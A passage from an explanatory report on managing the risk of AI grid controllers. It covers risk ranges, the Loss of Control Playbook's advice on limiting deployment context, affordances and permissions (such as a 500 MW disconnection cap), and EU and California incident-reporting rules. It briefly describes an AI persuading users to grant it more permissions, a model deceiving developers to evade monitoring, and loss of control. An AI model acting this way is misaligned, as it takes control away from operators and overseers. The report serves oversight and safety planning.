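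Drills could narrow the estimated range for operators and safety devices, and simulations could narrow the range for the spread of the blackout. If together they cut each of those ranges to a factor of two, the range for the whole chain would fall from a factor of 200 to 20.

The method's results are unsuitable as estimates of expected loss because it uses the highest estimate when assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, and its summary reports the most serious scenario in each category instead of adding the scenarios together. This keeps a severe risk from disappearing in an average, but a system with one serious scenario can get the same rating as a system with fifty. Wisakanto and colleagues described the method's assessment workbook as an early version in its first user tests, so nobody yet knows how well its ratings predict accidents.

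### Limiting what the AI can do

If the probabilities are this uncertain, it may be easier to limit the harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It divides losses of control into deviations, which are fairly easy to contain; bounded losses, which do great damage but which people can still stop; and strict loss of control, which ends in human extinction. Because nobody yet understands well which abilities and tendencies of an AI system lead to such events, the playbook concentrates on three things that the system's owner can decide.

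The deployment context is where people use the system and for what purpose. Critical infrastructure counts as high-stakes, and the owner should check whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Affordances are the system's means of acting, such as a link to circuit breakers. For each one, the owner should ask whether the task requires it and what else it would let the system do. Permissions determine how the system may use its affordances, and should be the minimum the task needs. Stix and colleagues also warn that a future system might persuade poorly informed users to give it more affordances and permissions.

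For the grid controller, the owner might let the AI disconnect up to 500 MW on its own and require a person's approval for more. On a 60,000 MW grid serving 29 million people, 500 MW supplies about 240,000 people. Cutting them off for four hours in mild weather would cause about 0.3 expected deaths at the Spanish rate, compared with about 120 for the 12-hour blackout of the whole grid. The limit reduces D however often the AI makes mistakes, as long as a separate device enforces it and the disconnection doesn't set off a cascade.

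But limits can slow the response to an emergency. In Texas in February 2021, the operators had to order a 3,000 MW disconnection at once, and the grid had less than five minutes to spare. If an AI with a 500 MW limit had been in charge, a person would have had to approve most of that order within those minutes. A better rule might allow larger disconnections when independent instruments confirm that the frequency is dangerously low. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly suggest that low-risk actions could be automatic, medium-risk ones need a person's approval, and high-risk ones need independent verification. The instruments would then be another barrier that engineers would have to test.

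Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that society will avoid a loss-of-control threat indefinitely, because companies and governments will face pressure to give AI more access and even systems with the right goals can malfunction. Their argument is theoretical, and they give no probability. The case for limiting permissions doesn't depend on their argument, since a 500 MW limit is equally useful against a programming mistake.

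### What the law requires companies to report

Better estimates will depend on records of AI near misses, but the main laws mostly require reports of actual harm. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental rights; or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models.

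| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | No general duty |
| EU code of practice, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Relevant near-miss data, as part of a report on a serious incident |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Certain cases of deception by a model |

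The Act's high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water, but it might not include a tool that only advises. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as critical infrastructure. The code of practice is voluntary, but since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

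The word "irreversible" could exclude even a large failure. Spain's grid was running again within 16 hours, so if AI caused a similar blackout, it might have to be reported because of the deaths rather than the disruption.

SB 53 comes closest to requiring a report of a near miss. Developers must report when a model deceives them to evade their controls or monitoring, even if nobody was hurt, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law's other categories of reportable incident, including loss of control of a model, all require some actual harm.

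Suppose an AI grid controller orders a needless disconnection of 5,000 MW and an operator cancels it with a minute to spare. None of the three rules would clearly require a report, since nobody was harmed and the AI deceived no one. The NRC would count a comparable event at a reactor as a precursor if the chance of core damage was high enough. A similar threshold for AI controllers would require a risk model to calculate the chance of a serious accident, but regulators could start with a simpler rule that requires a report whenever a person or a safety device blocks a command above a certain size. If the report included the AI model's version, where else the model is used, what stopped the command and how much time was left, analysts could begin to estimate λ, β and q for AI controllers before a serious accident.
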